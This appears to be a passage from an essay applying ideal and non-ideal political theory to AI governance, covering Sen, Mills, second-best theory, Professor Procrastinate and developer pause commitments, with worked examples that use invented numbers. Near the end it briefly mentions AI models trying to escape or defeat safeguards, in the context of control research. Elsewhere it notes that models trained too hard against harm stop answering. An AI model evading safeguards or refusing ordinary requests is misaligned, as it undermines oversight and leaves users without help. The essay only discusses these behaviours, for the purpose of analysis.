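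A defender of Sen can accept that people need principles to judge the two licensing schemes, because a principle such as "nobody should hold unchecked power" is not a picture of a perfect society. Anyone who draws such a picture uses principles like this one to choose it, and could have applied them directly to the schemes. The Crooked Timber post rejects Sen's claim that ideals are redundant but argues that this matters little, because Sen was right about where philosophers should put their effort.

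Simmons's reply, that the nearest improvement may lead away from the goal, is more of a problem for Sen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can pass one of two laws. Under a safety pact, the leading developers adopt strict testing at once, and in return the government promises not to change the rules for ten years. The pact lowers the annual risk of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Under a reporting law, every developer must register its large training runs and let officials inspect them. This lowers the risk only to 1.8 per cent, but the law comes up for renewal after three years. By then officials may know enough to write a much better one that would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent.

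The pact is the better choice for this year alone. Over ten years, the yearly risks under the pact add up to about 15 per cent. Under the reporting law, they add up to about 9 per cent if the better law follows and 18 per cent if it doesn't, so the reporting law is the better choice over that period if the better law has more than about a one in three chance of passing.

Simmons is right that the law that does more good now may be the wrong one. But the calculation compares two real laws, as Sen recommends, over ten years instead of one, and it uses no picture of ideal AI governance. It does require at least a rough idea of which later laws would be worth having, because keeping options open has no value if all the options are bad.

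Sen's lecture also contains an argument about whom a proposal should address. Most theories of justice since Hobbes base people's duties on the mutual benefits of cooperation. Sen thought that power creates duties too. People who can make a change that they see will reduce injustice have a strong reason to make it, even if they get nothing in return. He took the idea from the Buddha, who held that humans have responsibilities to animals because humans are so much more powerful. On this view, a developer that discovers how its models break into other companies' systems ought to warn those companies whatever its rivals do, because it is the one that knows. The argument is weaker where acting alone achieves little, since a company that pauses while a reckless rival overtakes it may never have had the power to reduce the danger.

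### What an idealised picture leaves out

Mills made his case in a 2005 article, *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Ideal theorists describe people and institutions as they would be in a just world, and push the real ones to the margins.
2. Most of what they omit is domination, exploitation, coercion and oppression, because a just world would have none.
3. The resulting picture looks most accurate to people whose lives already come closest to it, and they are the privileged.
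4. Ideal theory therefore suits the privileged, and it leaves everyone else without an account of what is happening to them.

Many proposals about AI have "society" decide how quickly to deploy it. Some people have no obvious way to take part in that decision, such as workers who label violent images for low pay, people arrested after a faulty facial recognition match, and citizens of countries with no frontier developer. A writer who starts by assuming that society decides together has little reason to ask how these people would get a say.

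Defenders of ideal theory reply that Mills's objection applies only to bad idealisation. An ideal can include protections against domination, and a theorist can use it on behalf of people whom others have ignored. The philosopher Tommie Shelby, for example, has used Rawls's principles to criticise how the United States treats its poor Black neighbourhoods. Plan A's transparency rules are also partly a protection against domination.

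Mills could accept most of this, since he thought that non-ideal theorists needed moral ideals too. He objected to theorists who ignore how society actually works. The remaining disagreement is about whether people who spend their time on ideals tend to ignore this in practice. Mills thought the record of political philosophy showed that they do. This may well be true of the philosophers he had in mind, but it is hard to test, and it doesn't follow that writers on AI have the same habit.

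Defenders of ideal theory have also made the same charge against their critics. If scholars must justify all their work by its immediate practical use, they may propose only small adjustments and stop asking whether the whole arrangement is wrong. AI governance is open to this charge because researchers who propose only what frontier developers would accept this year will produce advice that suits those developers. Each charge depends on one kind of theory dominating, so neither has much force in a field where people do both.

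### One real institution against another

Demsetz's argument comes from a 1969 article on how economies produce inventions. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in research because inventors bear the risk while others capture much of the benefit, and that governments should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz objected that Arrow had compared a real market with a perfect allocation of resources. Every real institution falls short of that standard, so the market's shortfall does not show that anything better is available. Demsetz called this kind of comparison the "nirvana" approach and thought economists should compare real arrangements with each other instead.

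People on both sides of the argument over self-regulation make this mistake. Critics of the companies can point out that OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. That is damning, but it doesn't show that a regulator would have noticed sooner. A real regulator would probably have fewer experts than OpenAI, depend on the company for information and face political pressure. Defenders of the companies can list these weaknesses, but the weaknesses support self-regulation only if the company acts on what its experts know.

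Suppose, with invented numbers again, that ten dangerous models appear over several years. A company's own staff recognise eight of them, but managers who fear losing customers hold back only four. A regulator with weaker staff recognises five and stops all five. The regulator misses half the dangerous models but still does better than the company. If it also delays many safe models, it may no longer be the better choice. If a law made companies pass their staff's warnings to the regulator, the regulator might stop six or seven.

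Demsetz's test also gives people a reason to design rules for the regulator they are likely to get. Kokotajlo's cap on computing power for research and training is a good example because it requires little expertise from officials.

Demsetz's test tends to favour whatever already exists. Companies have a record of regulating themselves, but a new agency for frontier AI would have none. Its supporters can only predict how it would behave, and its opponents can always predict that it would fail. One answer is to use the records of regulators in similar industries, though these rarely settle the matter. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Yet flying on US airlines became very safe under the same agency. Citing only one of these facts would again be choosing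 a convenient comparison.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Gaus developed his argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Its main steps are these:

1. How well an arrangement works depends on how its parts fit together, so changing one part changes what the others do.
2. People learn how parts fit together from experience, and their experience is of societies much like their own.
3. They can therefore judge nearby arrangements fairly well, and distant ones badly.
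4. Sometimes the best nearby improvement lies in a different direction from the ideal.
5. Anyone who then heads for the ideal gives up a likely gain for a very uncertain one.

Defenders of ideals as targets face the problem that people are least able to choose a target well when they most need one. If every small improvement also led towards the best arrangement, people could keep improving things without knowing what that arrangement was. A target is useful because improvements can interfere with each other, as when poorly enforced export controls make a later agreement harder to verify. But the same interference makes it hard to predict how a distant arrangement would work, and therefore whether it is a good target.

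Research on forecasting partly supports Gaus. The best forecasters make useful predictions about society five or even ten years ahead, but beyond that they do little better than chance. Plan A's deal begins three years after publication, within that range, but its superintelligence arrives after fourteen years, beyond it. Karl Popper had earlier argued that people's aims also change. If people revise their ultimate aim along the way, steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one.

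Defenders of ideals usually reply that they can set a target using their best current guess and revise it as they learn. This is sensible, but a guess that people expect to revise is a weak reason to give up something definite now.

AI makes Gaus's advice to focus on nearby arrangements harder to follow, because conditions change quickly and local knowledge goes out of date, perhaps as fast as plans do. What companies and evaluators know about safety comes from models weaker than the ones they will soon have. A company that has spent years arguing that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe has learned little about how to argue that a strong one is safe.

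Gaus favoured an open society in which people with different outlooks try different things and learn from one another. For AI governance, this suggests laws with expiry dates, different audit rules in different places, and reforms chosen partly for what officials would learn from them. The reporting law in the earlier example is one such reform. It doesn't describe a final arrangement, but it leaves officials better able to design one. Learning by trial and error has a limit, however. Governments can try three kinds of audit and keep the best, but they can't do the same with ways of handling a model that might escape control, because they may not recover from the first mistake.

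### Non-ideal theory in AI ethics

The debate reached AI ethics through work on fairness. By 2020 researchers had proposed many mathematical tests of whether a system that helps decide on jobs, loans or bail treats groups of people fairly. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that these researchers were doing ideal theory, often without realising it. The researchers imagined a feature that a fair world would have, measured how far a real system's decisions were from it, and adjusted the system to close the gap.

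*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) explains how applying the standards of a just world can go wrong. In a just world, race would make no difference to hiring decisions, so a developer might remove it from the data. But a system can still infer race from postcodes, names or school courses, and without data on race the developer can no longer detect or correct the discrimination.

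Another test, demographic parity, requires a system to make favourable decisions equally often for each group. Suppose that, because of poverty and past injustice, 40 of every 100 defendants in one group would commit a crime if released on bail, compared with 20 of every 100 in another, and that the system could predict perfectly which defendants would do so. Parity would require it to detain the same share of each group, say 30 of every 100. For every 100 defendants in each group, it would then detain ten people from the second group who would not have committed a crime and release ten from the first who would, many of them against neighbours in the same poorer group. The decisions would look more like those of a fair world, but the poverty would be unchanged. This is an example of the second best, where copying one feature of an ideal makes things worse because the other features are missing.

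Fazelpour and Lipton wanted researchers to study what causes an injustice and who is in a position to change it. Their criticism applies well to simple numerical targets, but they were writing about decision systems, so it extends to the governance of companies only by analogy. An ideal developer would publish a scaling policy, safety cases and test results, but a regulator who scores companies by counting such documents may get little besides the documents. The criticism is not an objection to ideals in general, since a theorist of ideal justice would also object to the bail example because it harms people and locks up the innocent.

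Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, welcomed this work but asked why the field had settled for idealised models. One reason was that AI ethics brings together people from many disciplines, nearly all of them new to some part of the subject. A philosopher and a programmer can easily agree that fairness is good and build a model of it, but they will find it much harder to agree on what fairness requires in a particular police department. Another reason was that technology companies funded much of the research and the conferences, which made it uncomfortable to ask whether a product should exist at all. The field had also paid little attention to labour, although workers inside the companies were doing much of the resisting and sometimes faced retaliation.

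Estrada offered these explanations as a participant in the field, without a survey or a comparison with fields funded in other ways. They are plausible, and it is worth asking whether they apply to AI governance, where it also matters who pays for the research. The remark about workers has held up, given how many employees of frontier developers spoke out in 2026.

People who attend only to existing conditions can miss a danger that doesn't exist yet, which is a serious drawback in a field where much of the concern is about future systems. Estrada also counted it as progress that AI ethics had largely got over its "early awkward obsession with superintelligence scenarios" and turned to the effects of AI on real communities. Attention to those effects was overdue, but six years later the leaders of frontier developers were asking governments to help slow the approach to superintelligence.

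Pattison argues that developers already practise non-ideal theory when they train their models to be aligned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a model. The developer trains a separate model to predict their choices, then trains the main model to give answers that the predictor scores highly. People only have to compare two options, as Sen recommended, without describing a perfect answer, let alone a perfectly just AI. Developers also patch failures as users find them, write most of their rules as prohibitions and expect to revise those rules. Pattison compares the work to climbing out of a pit, which people can do by many routes, rather than climbing a mountain with a single summit.

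Pattison argues that this method has made models much less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text, and that its success weakens the claim that progress requires an ideal. Within alignment this is reasonable evidence, but Pattison's definitions make the conclusion easier to reach. Pattison counts a method as ideal theory only if it begins by trying to describe perfect justice, which hardly any engineer or official does. Developers still have aims for their models, and even Anthropic's constitution, which Pattison describes as a partly improvised list of principles, has since grown into a statement of how its model should act and why.

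One of Pattison's examples also supports the other side. Models that go through too many rounds of training against harm stop answering questions, because silence is nearly always harmless. Someone has to decide what the models are for, because avoiding bad outcomes is not enough to guide their training.

The lesson applies poorly to governance. A developer can collect huge numbers of comparisons, see the results quickly and retrain the model if they are bad. A government can pass a major AI law perhaps once in several years, and the companies it regulates will look for ways around it. Pattison also suggests that ideals may become useful again for planning over long periods, promoting good outcomes as well as preventing harm, and settling deep moral conflicts. The examples of long-range planning include policy proposals and the management of existential risk, so these exceptions cover a large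 part of AI governance.

### How much to give up for later

Some philosophers now think much of this dispute is not about method. Sen and Simmons could agree on how to compare the safety pact with the reporting law and still choose differently if they disagree about how likely the better law is, or how much present safety a government may trade for future safety.

The comparison also depends heavily on the time available. Over ten years, the reporting law was the safer choice if it had just a one in three chance of leading to a better law. If the dangerous period is the next four years, the total risk under the pact is about 6 per cent. Under the reporting law, it is 5.9 per cent if the better law passes on time and 7.2 per cent if it doesn't. The reporting law is then safer only if the better law has more than a nine in ten chance of passing on time.

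There is also a moral question about who bears the risk. Under the reporting law, people face an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk in each of the first three years for the sake of a law that may never pass. Some would say a government has no right to impose this on them, and others that it owes at least as much to the people who will be alive later. Officials who agree about the value of ideals can still disagree about this, or about whether they have four years or ten.

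## When the ideal agent's choice is bad advice for the actual one

Defenders and critics of ideals disagree about whether describing a perfect actor is worthwhile. Someone with a good description still has to decide how to use it, because a real company can make things worse by doing what a perfect one would do.

### An example to copy or an adviser to listen to

In *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson (1975) imagined a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson used the example to show that people can want something without valuing it at all. Michael Smith (1995) adapted it in *Internal Reasons*, where the player is so angry after her defeat that if she went up to her opponent, she could not stop herself from hitting her.

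A fully rational version of this player would walk over and shake hands. If the real player tried to do the same, she would hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. As an advisor who knows about the real player's temper, the rational version would instead want her to leave the court and calm down. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, calls these two approaches the exemplar model and the advisor model, and thinks the second makes better sense of what the player has reason to do. In a later paper, Smith and Philip Pettit claimed that the real player has no reason at all to shake hands. That seems too strong. One could also say that she has a reason, that her temper defeats it, and that she ought to be sorry about this.

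Copying an ideal agent goes wrong in calmer cases too. A fully rational person who knows everything relevant has no reason to look for more information or work on her reasoning, but real people often do. Philosophers call overlooking this difference the conditional fallacy. Similarly, an ideal AI company would have little use for outside evaluators, a hotline for worried staff or a board that can overrule the chief executive, because it would never deceive itself about a test result. A real company might, so it would lose checks it needs if it copied the ideal one.

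An adviser has to decide which of the agent's faults to take as given. If the adviser accepts none of them, the advice is the handshake again. If the adviser accepts all of them, the only possible advice is what the agent was going to do anyway. Tubert holds fixed what the agent is capable of doing, along with any desires that do not depend on other desires, and corrects desires that rest on a mistake. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but that really contains petrol. His adviser should accept his taste for gin but not his wish to drink from that glass.

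A developer might want revenue, and might want to release a model this month because its managers believe customers will leave if they have to wait. On Tubert's approach, the adviser accepts the wish for revenue and checks the belief about customers. If the customers would wait, the hurry rests on a false belief, like the wish to drink the petrol. If they would leave, the adviser has to find something that a company in that position can do.

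Johnson (1997) criticized the adviser model in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, arguing that the example model can easily handle cases like the squash player's. For instance, one might treat her temper as part of the situation and ask what a rational person would do there. The two models would then differ less than Smith thought, and the mistake would be to leave her temper out.

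*Good advice and rational action* (2000) raises the more awkward problem that nobody can find out what their fully rational self would advise. People take advice only from other people. In AI governance the adviser is a researcher, an official or a campaigner, with blind spots and aims of their own. A campaigner who advises careless managers treats their desires mainly as obstacles rather than trying to serve them. Even faultless advisers might disagree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tied the objectivity of morality to the idea that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he wrote that the route he took in the earlier book leads to a dead end.

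The adviser model suggests that the writer of a proposal would do better to ask what to recommend to this company with these managers than to ask what a better company would do in its place. But the model does not supply an authority who can settle the answer.

### When other actors will not do their part

The squash player's trouble comes from herself. A developer with perfect self-control can still do harm by copying the ideal, because the ideal may work only if other developers follow it too. Economists have a general result about this. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published it in 1956 as *The General Theory of Second Best*:

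1. Suppose that the best possible arrangement requires several conditions to hold at once.
2. Suppose that something prevents one of them from holding.
3. Then the best arrangement still available will, in general, depart from the other conditions as well, even if people could meet them.

So an arrangement that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer. In a textbook example, an ideal economy has competition between firms and makes factories pay for the damage their smoke does. If the government can't make a monopoly pay for its smoke, breaking up the monopoly may leave people worse off, because competing firms would produce more and so pollute more.

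The proof treats the failed condition as an extra constraint and solves for the best arrangement again. Each remaining condition then gains a term that measures how the quantity it governs interacts with the failed condition. If they don't interact, the term is zero and the old rule still holds. Suppose a rival refuses to pause. A developer probably still has a duty to keep hostile states from stealing its models, but it may no longer have a duty to publish its research if the rival will use that research to go faster.

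In one small example, war game players adopted Plan A's limits on computing power without its transparency rules. The partial plan did much worse than the full one, and the players could not have seen this by counting the features they had adopted.

Economists have argued about what officials should do with the theorem. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that those who can achieve neither the best nor the second best should, under fairly general conditions, follow the ideal rules piecemeal wherever they can. His reasoning is roughly that someone who doesn't know which way to depart from the ideal is as likely to depart in the wrong direction as in the right one. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputed this on the grounds that the effect of any one change depends on its context. He had already complained, in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*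 (2007), that economists who defend such rules often build models that include only a few of the real economy's distortions.

Ng's advice fits best where officials know nothing about the direction of the error. Ignorance is common in AI governance, which makes the advice appealing, but officials often know something about that direction. A developer considering a pause usually has some idea whether its rival will follow.

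*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the theory of second best as suited to blackboard demonstrations and useless for public questions, which call for plausible reasoning. This is partly fair, because nobody can derive from the theorem whether a given company should pause. But the theorem does rule out the common argument that a step must be an improvement because it is part of the ideal. By contrast, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem matters for choosing the principles behind policies as well as the policies themselves, though most people think it matters only for the policies. If so, a principle such as "developers should be open with each other" would need the same scrutiny as a rule about pausing.

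### A pause with one rival

In an example with invented numbers, one AI developer is careful and another is careless. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If both continue and the careful one takes care, it is 10 per cent. If only the careful one pauses, it is 14 per cent, because the careless developer then leads and nobody careful is studying the newest models.

If everyone complied, the careful developer should pause. In the actual case, the rival might not. If q is the chance that the rival also pauses, pausing gives a risk of 2q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 12q, while continuing gives a risk of 10. Pausing is therefore better only if q is more than one third.

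The one third depends almost entirely on the figure of 14 per cent, which could plausibly be too high. If the careful developer pauses, one fewer company is building dangerous models. The rival may also feel less pressure to hurry, and may slow down because it has fewer of the leader's ideas to copy. If a lone pause therefore left the risk at 8 per cent, pausing would give a risk of 8 − 6q per cent, which is below 10 even if the rival is certain not to follow.

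| Risk if only the careful developer pauses (invented) | Chance of the rival following that makes pausing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 8% | any, including zero |
| 11% | more than 11% |
| 14% | more than 33% |
| 18% | more than 50% |

Two advisers who accept the theorem and agree about everything except the first column can therefore give opposite advice. Nobody has measured that number. The people best placed to estimate it work for the careful developer, which would lose money by pausing and so has a motive to believe the higher figures. Anthropic's 2026 argument against pausing alone depends on an estimate of this kind, as does the familiar remark that somebody else will build it anyway. A company that relies on such an argument should at least publish its estimate and the reasons for it.

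The careful developer can also make a competitor-contingent commitment, offering to pause if its rival does. If the rival accepts, the risk is 2 per cent, and if it refuses, both carry on and the risk is 10 per cent. If the chance of acceptance is s, the overall risk is 10 − 8s per cent, which is lower than if both carry on whenever s is above zero. The offer is also better than pausing first if the rival is equally likely to respond to either and a lone pause would leave the risk at 14 per cent. With an even chance of acceptance, the risk is 6 per cent with the offer and 8 per cent with pausing first.

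Pausing first can still be the better choice if it persuades a rival that would ignore an offer. If the offer has a one in ten chance of acceptance, it gives a risk of 9.2 per cent, and pausing first does better if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of persuading the rival to pause too. If a lone pause would instead leave the risk at 8 per cent, pausing first is better whenever the rival is as likely to follow the pause as to accept the offer. The offer is also worth little unless each developer can check that the other has stopped.

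### Professor Procrastinate

The careful developer may also have to worry about its own later conduct. Philosophers discuss this problem using Professor Procrastinate, a character Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described in 1986, adapting a case Holly Smith published in 1978. Chung (2019) retells the story in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. A journal invites the professor to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. The best outcome is for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, so nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody less suitable will review it.

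Nothing stops Procrastinate from writing the review except himself, and the two main views agree that he is able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines them roughly as follows:

- Actualism: people ought to do an act if what would in fact happen if they did it is better than what would happen if they did anything else. Procrastinate ought to decline.
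- Possibilism: people ought to do an act if it is part of the best course of action they could follow over the rest of their lives. Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of accepting and writing.

The usual objection to possibilism is that it can require an act that leads to disaster. Even if someone would die because Procrastinate accepted the review and didn't write it, possibilism implies that he should accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write the review, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write it.

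Another objection is that a friend who knew Procrastinate would tell him to decline, so declining must be what he ought to do. The possibilist Fred Feldman agreed about the advice but denied that it settles what Procrastinate ought to do. He imagined a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, at a moment when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. The child ought to turn right, even though nobody should tell him to. On Feldman's view, an adviser should say whatever will lead to the best result, even when it is false.

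So actualists and possibilists can agree on what to tell Procrastinate, even though they disagree about his duty. This helps people who write proposals, since they mostly want to know what to recommend, but publishing the recommendation can cause problems. A friend can advise Procrastinate in private, but regulators, rivals and journalists will read a report that advises a company not to promise more than it will deliver, and some of them will take it as permission to promise less.

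### Promising a future pause

Any demanding commitment raises Procrastinate's problem. Jennie Louise applies the same distinction to a person considering committing to a life of sacrifice. A developer's commitment might be a promise to pause training once its models reach some dangerous level of ability.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a promise the company keeps is worth 10, no promise is worth 6, and a promise it breaks is worth 0. A broken promise is worst because others will have relied on it. For example, a legislature may have delayed a law, and a rival may have slowed down. If the company has probability p of keeping the promise, making it is worth 10p on average, which exceeds 6 only if p is above 0.6. A company with an even chance of keeping its promise does better not to make one, but possibilism requires it to promise because it could keep the promise and achieve the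 outcome worth 10.

This calculation goes beyond actualism as Jackson and Pargetter first stated it. They assumed a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do, and used that assumption to answer the objection that he has duties he can't fulfil together. On their view he ought to decline, and he also ought to accept and write. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would accept and then fail to write, so he would have no duty to decline and would have done everything he ought.

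*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, points out that this answer does not work when all anyone knows is that he is very likely not to write the review. The post concludes that he simply ought to decline because the odds are bad, even if he would beat them, although it would be good if he wrongly accepted and then wrote the review. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, have since developed a probability-based alternative to both views. A company has only probabilities to go on, since nobody knows what its board will do in three years. If p is 0.7, the company would be right to promise and wrong to break the promise later.

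The company can also change p, a larger difference from the professor as philosophers usually describe him. It could hand the decision to an outside body, set aside enough money to survive the pause, or ask a legislature to make the promise binding. Suppose p is 0.5, and these safeguards raise it to 0.9 but lower the expected value by 1. A bare promise is then worth 5, no promise is worth 6, and a promise with the safeguards is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8.

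An ideal company would not spend the 1, because it would keep its word anyway. Under possibilism the real company shouldn't spend it either, since its best option is to make a bare promise and keep it. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson illustrate this weakness with the example of Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, which bores him. He could play video games tonight and still give the money, but he won't. Possibilism permits him to play the games, and so excuses him from doing anything about his apathy.

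### Failings as an excuse

Actualism has a worse reputation for excusing people. Professor Procrastinate escapes a duty to review because he is lazy, and a company would escape a duty to promise because it is greedy, much like Estlund's Bill, who pleads selfishness as an excuse.

An extreme example in the literature is a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but under actualism he ought to kill the one. A company might similarly reason that it has to release a fairly dangerous model now, because otherwise its investors will push it into releasing a far more dangerous one next year. The managers would be treating their own later decision to give in as something outside their control.

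Jackson and Pargetter can reply that the murderer also ought to kill nobody over the two days, and that he violates this duty if he kills today. In the same way, Procrastinate does something wrong unless he accepts and writes. This reply requires them to reject the seemingly obvious principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also leaves Procrastinate with two incompatible instructions, and critics complain that the theory does not specify which takes priority.

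Michael McKinsey's 1979 reply ranks a person's duties. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none. If he presses the third, he fails in three duties: to press nothing, failing that to press the first, and failing that to press the second. Similarly, the company's first duty is to promise the pause and keep the promise, and its second is to promise nothing. It fails in one duty if it promises nothing, and in both if it makes the promise and breaks it. If the company predicts that it would break the promise, it has a reason to promise nothing, but it still fails in its first duty by doing so.

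Another group of philosophers, the securitists, would accept a prediction as an excuse only when it concerns something the agent can't control now. If Procrastinate would accept the invitation while already planning not to write the review, he can drop that plan today, so he ought to accept and sincerely intend to write it. If he would fail despite that intention, he should decline. The same test works fairly well on companies. Managers can cite a likely breach as their reason for not making a promise if they would keep it but expect new owners to replace them, but not if they themselves intend to abandon it when it becomes expensive. Critics such as Timmerman object that securitism still excuses people whose later selves will behave badly, and can still require them to do terrible things.

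In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Yishai Cohen proposed using two senses of "ought". Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, favours a version that is possibilist about which acts are right and actualist about how to decide. On this view, people should judge Procrastinate by the review he could have written, but he should decide whether to accept the invitation by asking whether he will write it. This version suits AI governance better than either simple view, because a critic can hold a company to what it could have done while an adviser plans for what it will probably do. The risk is that the company will present the adviser's advice as a judgment that it acted rightly.

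One check on this is how the company treats outside constraints. With the invented values, a law that guaranteed the pause would raise the outcome from 6 to 10, so a company that really fears breaking its promise has a strong reason to want such a law. If it pleads weakness but lobbies against anything that would make up for that weakness, the plea is an excuse. It may have honest objections to a particular bill, but then it can say what bill it would accept.

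Outsiders should also make their own estimate of p, because the company's estimate will tend to be high when it wants credit for promising and low when it would rather not promise. Past behaviour is the best evidence, though the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short to show much about whether either company would keep a promise to stop for a year.

Rivals will also estimate how likely the careful developer is to hold out. Suppose the careless developer would follow a pause with a probability of 0.5 if it were sure the careful one would hold out, and that this probability falls in proportion to its doubts. If it puts the chance of holding out at 0.6, it will follow with a probability of only 0.3. When pausing alone carries a risk of 14 per cent, that is too low to make pausing worthwhile, even before counting the chance that the pause collapses.

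## Plans for developers that will do more or less

The advice to a developer considering a pause or a promise depended on guesses about what its rival, or its own board, would do later. Some researchers have tried to give advice that needs fewer such guesses. One approach is to recommend a direction of change, which actors can follow whatever they are doing now. Another is to write several plans, each for a different level of will, meaning how much speed, money and convenience a developer would give up for safety.

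### A direction of change

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked how that should change what people want from policy. People already disagree about what to want. Philosophers usually respond by defending one standard or working out what follows from each of several. Bostrom and colleagues instead looked for changes that people with many different standards would all have reason to make. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for an arrow attached to every point in a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way somebody in that position should move.

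Their schematic example is about economic equality:

1. Let X be the emphasis that someone thinks states should give to equality under present circumstances.
2. Let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring.
3. Then f_Y(X) is the emphasis that the same person should want states to give to equality in those circumstances.

In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, such as 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. A person who starts at 2 moves to 3, and a person who starts at 7 moves to 8. They disagree as much as before, but both want more equality than they did, so they might support the same first step. The function could also be more complicated. Some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others became more important, and people would then have to think about equality differently.

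Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons to move towards sharing. For people who dislike inequality, the reason is that wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so AI that replaced workers would tend to widen the gap. Selfish people should favour sharing as something like insurance, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a one in ten chance of power over ten lives. For people who care about fairness, the example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk, so she should get a share of the benefits.

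Sharing would also become much cheaper. Paying everyone alive in 2018 a basic income of $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion, nearly four times that year's world output. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times larger, the same income would cost 5 per cent of output.

Growth can even make it less important how much people care about a goal. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner deciding whether to discourage factory farming, which would make meat more expensive. Suppose that the cost to consumers is a fixed sum, and that a given sum matters half as much to people who are twice as rich. Then a planner who cares a hundredth as much about animals as another planner will still act, but only when the country is a hundred times richer than it was when the other planner acted. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all will never act. This is encouraging for goals that money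 can buy. But a developer that slows down loses some of its lead as well as money, and growing richer does not help it regain that lead if its rivals are growing richer too.

Bostrom and colleagues keep only recommendations that pass a test of universalizability, meaning roughly that the change would still be desirable if everyone made it. For example, the special circumstances might give two countries stronger reasons than usual to harm each other, but a general recommendation to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" would benefit neither. The test also rules out advising all AI developers to race harder. Each developer may still have a stronger private reason to race when the prize is superintelligence, though, and advice that ignores this reason may persuade none of them.

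The method also works only if the implications of superintelligence follow patterns across ideologies. If they were unrelated, moving the person at 2 up to 6 and the person at 7 down to 3, for example, f would only list a separate result for each ideology. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that analysts would then have to go back to defending one standard or working through many. They think they have found enough patterns to avoid this. But a person who expects to own the winning company and doesn't care about fairness still has little reason to want more sharing.

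Knowing whether a developer should do more or less of something also does not settle how much it should change. A developer that uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety might learn that it should use more, but not whether to use 6 per cent or 60. Knowing the direction also helps little when two goals conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want more emphasis on both fast progress and safety. They recognise that speed matters most to people who hope AI will arrive in time to save their own lives or their families', so the right balance between speed and safety depends on the same values that Bostrom and colleagues had hoped not to judge.

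Partly carrying out a proposal may also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest compensating people for risks that others impose on them, but warn in a footnote that if innovators had to pay for the harm they risk and got nothing for the good they do to others, their incentives could be worse than if they were neither charged nor rewarded. This is another example of the problem of the second best. More caution is sensible for the industry as a whole, but a careful developer that paused alone could leave everyone at greater risk. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete policies to later work.

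### Magma

A writer can deal with such trade-offs by deciding what a particular developer wants and how long it has. Joshua Clymer, who also led the 2024 paper on categories of safety case, did this in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). The plan is for "Magma", an imaginary responsible developer whose only objective is to reduce extreme risks. The name comes from a 2022 story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

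Because Magma has only one objective, it doesn't need to weigh safety against profit, and it can treat revenue, influence and its place in the race as means to that end. Clymer describes three outcomes that Magma could work towards. It could hand over its research to AIs that it has good reason to trust, join other developers in a long pause, or give up and let itself be overtaken. Few companies that valued winning for its own sake would consider giving up.

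Clymer also advises Magma to scale up its models aggressively at first and to spend most of its safety effort preparing for more dangerous ones, roughly on the grounds that early models pose less risk and that Magma can do more good from near the front. Whether this is good advice depends heavily on who follows it. An ordinary company that followed it would be copying an exemplar, like the squash player who tries to shake hands. The parts of the plan that a commercial company finds easy come first, so it could scale aggressively and never get as far as giving up its lead.

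### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) is about developers unlike Magma. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. He sorts developers into "regimes" by their resources and their willingness to reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

In the safety case regime, developers are so cautious that the total risk would be minimal if they all behaved this way. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean that a developer wants less than a 1 per cent chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if the model tries fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. (If models escaped only when they tried hard, a developer that just met the 5 per cent target would meet the 1 per cent target only if the chance of the model trying were below one in five.) He doubts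 that developers under competitive pressure will hold themselves to this standard.

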